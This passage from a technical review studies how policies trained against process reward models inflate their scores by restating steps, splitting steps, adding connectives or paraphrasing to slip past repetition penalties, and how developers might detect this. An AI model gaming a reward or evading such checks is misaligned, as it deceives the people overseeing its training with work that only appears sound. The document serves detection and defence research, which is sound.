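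The length-adjusted rule works best on low-scoring traces. In the earlier four-step example, two restatements raise the adjusted mean from 0.67 to 0.697, a 4% increase, which is too small for the rule to flag. If the original mean were 0.4 instead of 0.75, the same restatements would raise the adjusted mean from 0.32 to 0.463, a 45% increase.

The reported rates are uncertain because some don't fit the formulas. The scorer-plus-critic rule flagged 5% of honest traces, but it could never flag an honest trace compared with itself, and Shihab and colleagues don't say what they compared these traces with. The length-adjusted rule should flag every reordered trace whose score rose by more than 10%. In the main test, 32.8% of reordered traces had score increases that large, but the rule flagged only 22%. The traces or thresholds must have differed between the two tests.

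A second PRM could replace the critic, since PRMs differ in what inflates their scores. Restating steps inflated the scores of 47.6% of traces under Qwen's PRM and 11.8% under Skywork's. If the two were independent, both scores would rise on only about 6% of traces, and a large disagreement between them would be a warning sign. PRMs trained on similar data probably share some weaknesses, so the real overlap is likely higher. Tiwari and colleagues also suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths, but their evidence that Qwen and Skywork complement each other is mixed. They write that Skywork reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question and Qwen mostly doesn't, yet in their table of averages the score drops more for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

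### Undoing a suspected edit

During training, a developer has no unedited version of a trace to compare against, but can approximate one by undoing the suspected edit, either by deleting a possible restatement or connective or by joining two steps that may once have been one. If the score falls, part of it came from the edit. No published work appears to measure how well this method detects the three exploits or how often it flags traces that contain none of them, but one can calculate what a good test would need.

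In the four-step example, with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, adding two restatements raises the mean from 0.75 to 0.817, and deleting them lowers it again. But deleting one of the sound steps that scored 0.9 also lowers the mean, from 0.75 to 0.70, so a lower score doesn't show whether the deleted line was a restatement or a necessary step. The developer also has to check whether the policy still reaches the right answer without the line. If the score falls but the success rate doesn't, the line was probably padding. If both fall, the line helped the policy reach the answer, as a summary in a long trace might.

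Measuring the success rate takes many attempts. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, 16 continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse to show the small benefit of a useful summary. Detecting a drop of five points with reasonable confidence would take about 500 continuations with the line and 500 without it.

To detect step fragmentation, the developer would join neighbouring steps and score the trace again. If the policy has split a step that would score 0.4 into two that score 0.7 and 0.6, joining them lowers the trace's minimum score from 0.6 to 0.4. A trace that wasn't split to raise its score could also fail this test. A PRM trained on short lines may give a long joined step a low score simply because the format is unfamiliar.

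A PRM trained on longer steps might avoid this problem. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trains one on both single steps and merged runs of consecutive steps, so that it can account for later steps that repair an earlier mistake. However, the merging happens only in the training data. In use, the model still scores one step at a time, so a policy that splits a claim still gets two scores. The paper presents the model as a way to evaluate traces, not to train a policy, and there seems to be no published test of it against restated or split steps.

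### Merging steps that mean the same

*GraphPO* (2026) merges reasoning states that mean the same thing. The policy writes many partial solutions to a question and summarises its reasoning after each step. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, and the program treats two states as equivalent if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. Equivalent states share evidence about which continuations succeed, and the program spends less computation exploring them separately.

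This merging can detect when two solutions reach the same state, but it doesn't catch a restatement within a single trace. To keep the graph free of loops, the program never compares a state with an earlier state on the same path.

Another part of the method does reduce the reward for restating. Each step earns

step reward = (success rate after the step − success rate before it) × (1 − similarity of the two states)

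Suppose a restatement appears to raise the success rate from 0.6 to 0.7, perhaps by chance, and the summary barely changes, with a similarity of 0.95. Its reward is 0.1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.005. A new result with the same effect on success and a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.04. But the discount also shrinks penalties. A flipped sign might lower the success rate by 0.5 and still leave the similarity at 0.95, in which case the penalty would be only 0.025.

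*GraphPO* also compares paths to the same state and favours those with fewer steps. If one path takes three steps and another takes five because of two restatements, their standardised lengths give advantages of +1 and −1. *GraphPO* multiplies these by the average success rate of the merged states, so with a rate of 0.8 they become +0.8 and −0.8. It penalises padding only if some other path reached the same state without it. Extra line breaks alone should make no difference, because it uses segments of a set length.

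In training Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method reached an average accuracy of 40.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 32.3% for GRPO and 37.7% for the best method that organises solutions as a tree. The policy's responses were also the shortest of those compared, as one would expect if it had learned to leave out repetition. But the main experiments didn't insert or count restatements, so they don't measure detection. They offer only indirect evidence about honest traces. Accuracy fell when the threshold was set too low, which *GraphPO* attributes to excessive merging.

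*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* merges steps by verdict rather than meaning. When a solution's result is wrong, it groups steps by whether they match the reference answer. This kind of merging limits the reward a model can get from restating steps, but it doesn't identify which steps are restatements.

### Benchmarks for redundant and circular steps

A scorer could also look for unnecessary steps directly. In *PRMBench*, Song and colleagues call a step redundant if removing it leaves the solution correct. They test circular logic separately because it is common. In a circular passage, the reasoning goes from A to C, back to A and only then to B. In the jar question, a policy might work out that a is 6, note that a + 1 is 7, subtract 1 to get 6 again and then add b. Every line is true, but the two middle steps are unnecessary. A program that looks for copied sentences would probably miss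 this more elaborate form of restatement.

As described earlier, most PRMs did no better than chance at telling redundant steps from necessary ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), a paper on generating training data for PRMs, also reports *PRMBench* results for both categories. It gives separate accuracies for sound and faulty steps, which makes the honest-trace error visible. A combined score can hide the difference between a scorer that detects problems and one that approves everything.

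RLHFlow passed 95% of sound steps and caught 13% of faulty ones overall. If those rates also held for redundancy, the model would flag an average of 0.26 redundant steps and 0.65 necessary ones in a 15-step trace with two redundant steps. About seven in ten of its flags would be wrong, even though it would flag only 5% of necessary steps.

### What to watch during training

A developer can compare a policy's traces with those the policy wrote before training. Each exploit should change the traces in a different way, as the table shows. These changes are predictions from the exploits' definitions, not measurements.

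| Exploit | Steps per trace | Tokens per step | Repeated content | Connectives per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | rises | may rise or fall | rises | little change |
| Step fragmentation | rises | falls | little change | little change |
| Connective padding | no change | rises slightly | little change | rises |

These statistics are easy to compute and don't require known correct answers, but they can change in the same way when a policy isn't gaming the reward. A policy that learns to work through calculations more carefully will also write more and shorter steps. The developer would have to read a sample of traces to see whether the new steps contain anything that could be wrong independently of the other steps.

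A monitor should also respond when the number of steps falls. Cheng and colleagues saw policies write a whole solution as one step or reply with only a stock phrase, and a rule that checked only for extra steps would have missed both.

Repetition is harder to measure than length. A count of identical phrases misses paraphrases, and one policy in Cheng's experiments avoided a repetition penalty by paraphrasing. Comparing meanings could catch this, but might also flag ordinary mathematics. When *GraphPO* compared partial solutions from separate attempts at the same question, many had a similarity above 0.9, even though none restated another. A developer would need to choose a threshold using traces without exploits on the same kind of problem. A language model could judge repetition instead, as in the prompt that told GPT-5-mini to look for repeated criticisms, but nobody reported that prompt's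 accuracy.

### Counting connectives

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, provide a word list that can be used to detect added connectives. Their method gives more weight to important reasoning steps when a model learns from written solutions. To see how this changed the model's style, they counted six types of words in its answers to the 2024 AIME. The causal type, which matters most for connective padding, includes "therefore", "thus", "hence", "consequently", "because" and "since". The other types mark contrast, correction, exploration, planning and verification.

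| Measure | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 56.70% | 66.67% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,653 | 10,537 |
| Causal connectives | 2.82% | 2.80% |
| Correction words | 1.06% | 1.16% |
| Verification words | 1.02% | 1.08% |
| All logic words | 8.846% | 8.862% |

Neither model was trained with a structure-based reward, so these figures show how often connectives occur without one. If the percentages refer to tokens, each answer contained about 300 causal connectives. A monitor should therefore look for changes in the rate, because a high absolute count would flag nearly every long trace. The comparison also shows that accuracy can rise by ten points while the causal rate hardly changes, although on 30 problems ten points is only three answers.

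The increase in the rate of logic words is too small to support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the answers became more coherent. Because the answers became shorter, the average number of logic words fell from about 942 to 934. This category also includes "and", "or" and most adverbs, so it is a poor measure of inference. The narrower causal list is also imprecise, because "since" can refer to time. A policy could avoid the listed words by writing "so" or "it follows that". A higher rate also doesn't show whether the extra connectives are accurate, so a reader would still have to check a sample.

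### The gap between reward and accuracy

The most direct warning sign is a reward that rises while accuracy doesn't. In training runs by Tiwari and colleagues, both PRMs' scores rose above 0.8 while the policies solved almost nothing. The researchers recommend such trial runs for any PRM before developers deploy it. The check requires known answers for some problems, but not for the whole training set.

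That answered set should be large enough that a real decline in accuracy can't easily be mistaken for chance. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 30 problems and under two with 800. The developer should also keep these problems out of training, since a policy could improve on them by memorising the answers.

A gap between reward and accuracy doesn't identify the exploit, because it would look much the same whether the policy padded its traces, abandoned its solutions or found some other weakness in the scorer. A gap can appear even when nothing is wrong. If a policy already answers nearly every question correctly, its accuracy can't rise much, but clearer reasoning could still raise its reward. Padding can also go unnoticed if restating steps raises the reward of right and wrong answers alike while the policy gets better at mathematics, because reward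 and accuracy then rise together.

### Training the scorer on harder mistakes

Developers can also try to make the PRM harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a PRM together with a generator, a second model that changes correct steps into plausible mistakes. The PRM gains 1 point for each step it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each error. The generator gains 1 point when the PRM accepts its wrong step, gets 0 when the PRM catches the mistake, and loses 1 if its step is still correct.

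The two models take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler mistakes. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps from reference solutions, which should make it less likely to reject valid reasoning. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps catching mistakes it has already learned to detect.

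Juneja and colleagues first used the PRM to guide four other models as they solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest existing PRM method, ReST-MCTS, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But the scores in their table support smaller gains of 2.3 points on average across five benchmarks and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest gain was 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. On MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new PRM did no better than ReST-MCTS with any of the four models.

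They also used the PRM as a reward for training Gemma-3-12B with GRPO, which is the more relevant test for reward hacking.

| Benchmark | No training | Right answers only | ReST-MCTS PRM | Adversarially trained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 86.8% |
| JEEBench | 43.2% | 48.2% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.6% | 40.0% | 43.2% | 48.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.0% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 65.7% |
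| AMC | 23.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 25.3% |

On average, training with the new process reward model (PRM) gave accuracy 4.4 points higher than ReST-MCTS and 7.1 points higher than rewarding correct answers. The policy evidently didn't collapse the way other policies trained against PRMs did. Accuracy alone can't show whether it restated steps, split them or added connectives.

The method may not protect against these exploits, because the generator loses a point whenever it writes a correct step. A harmless restatement, half of a split calculation and a sound step that begins with "therefore" are all correct steps. The generator learns to avoid the edits that a padding policy would make, so the PRM gets little training in giving them a lower score. Some restatements may be an exception, because the program judges whether a step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations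 with a reference solution. If the generator replaced the expected step with a true restatement of an earlier one, the numbers might not match, and the program could label the restatement as a mistake.

To train against padding, a developer would have to reward the generator for raising the PRM's score without changing the correctness of the trace. The developer would also have to train the PRM to judge whether each step adds anything, as well as whether it is correct.

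Misleading connectives are closer to the mistakes that this training targets, since they misstate what follows from what. But the trained PRM missed some similar errors. It accepted one solution that applied an alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used an inequality whose conditions weren't met. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too small to produce good examples of such errors.
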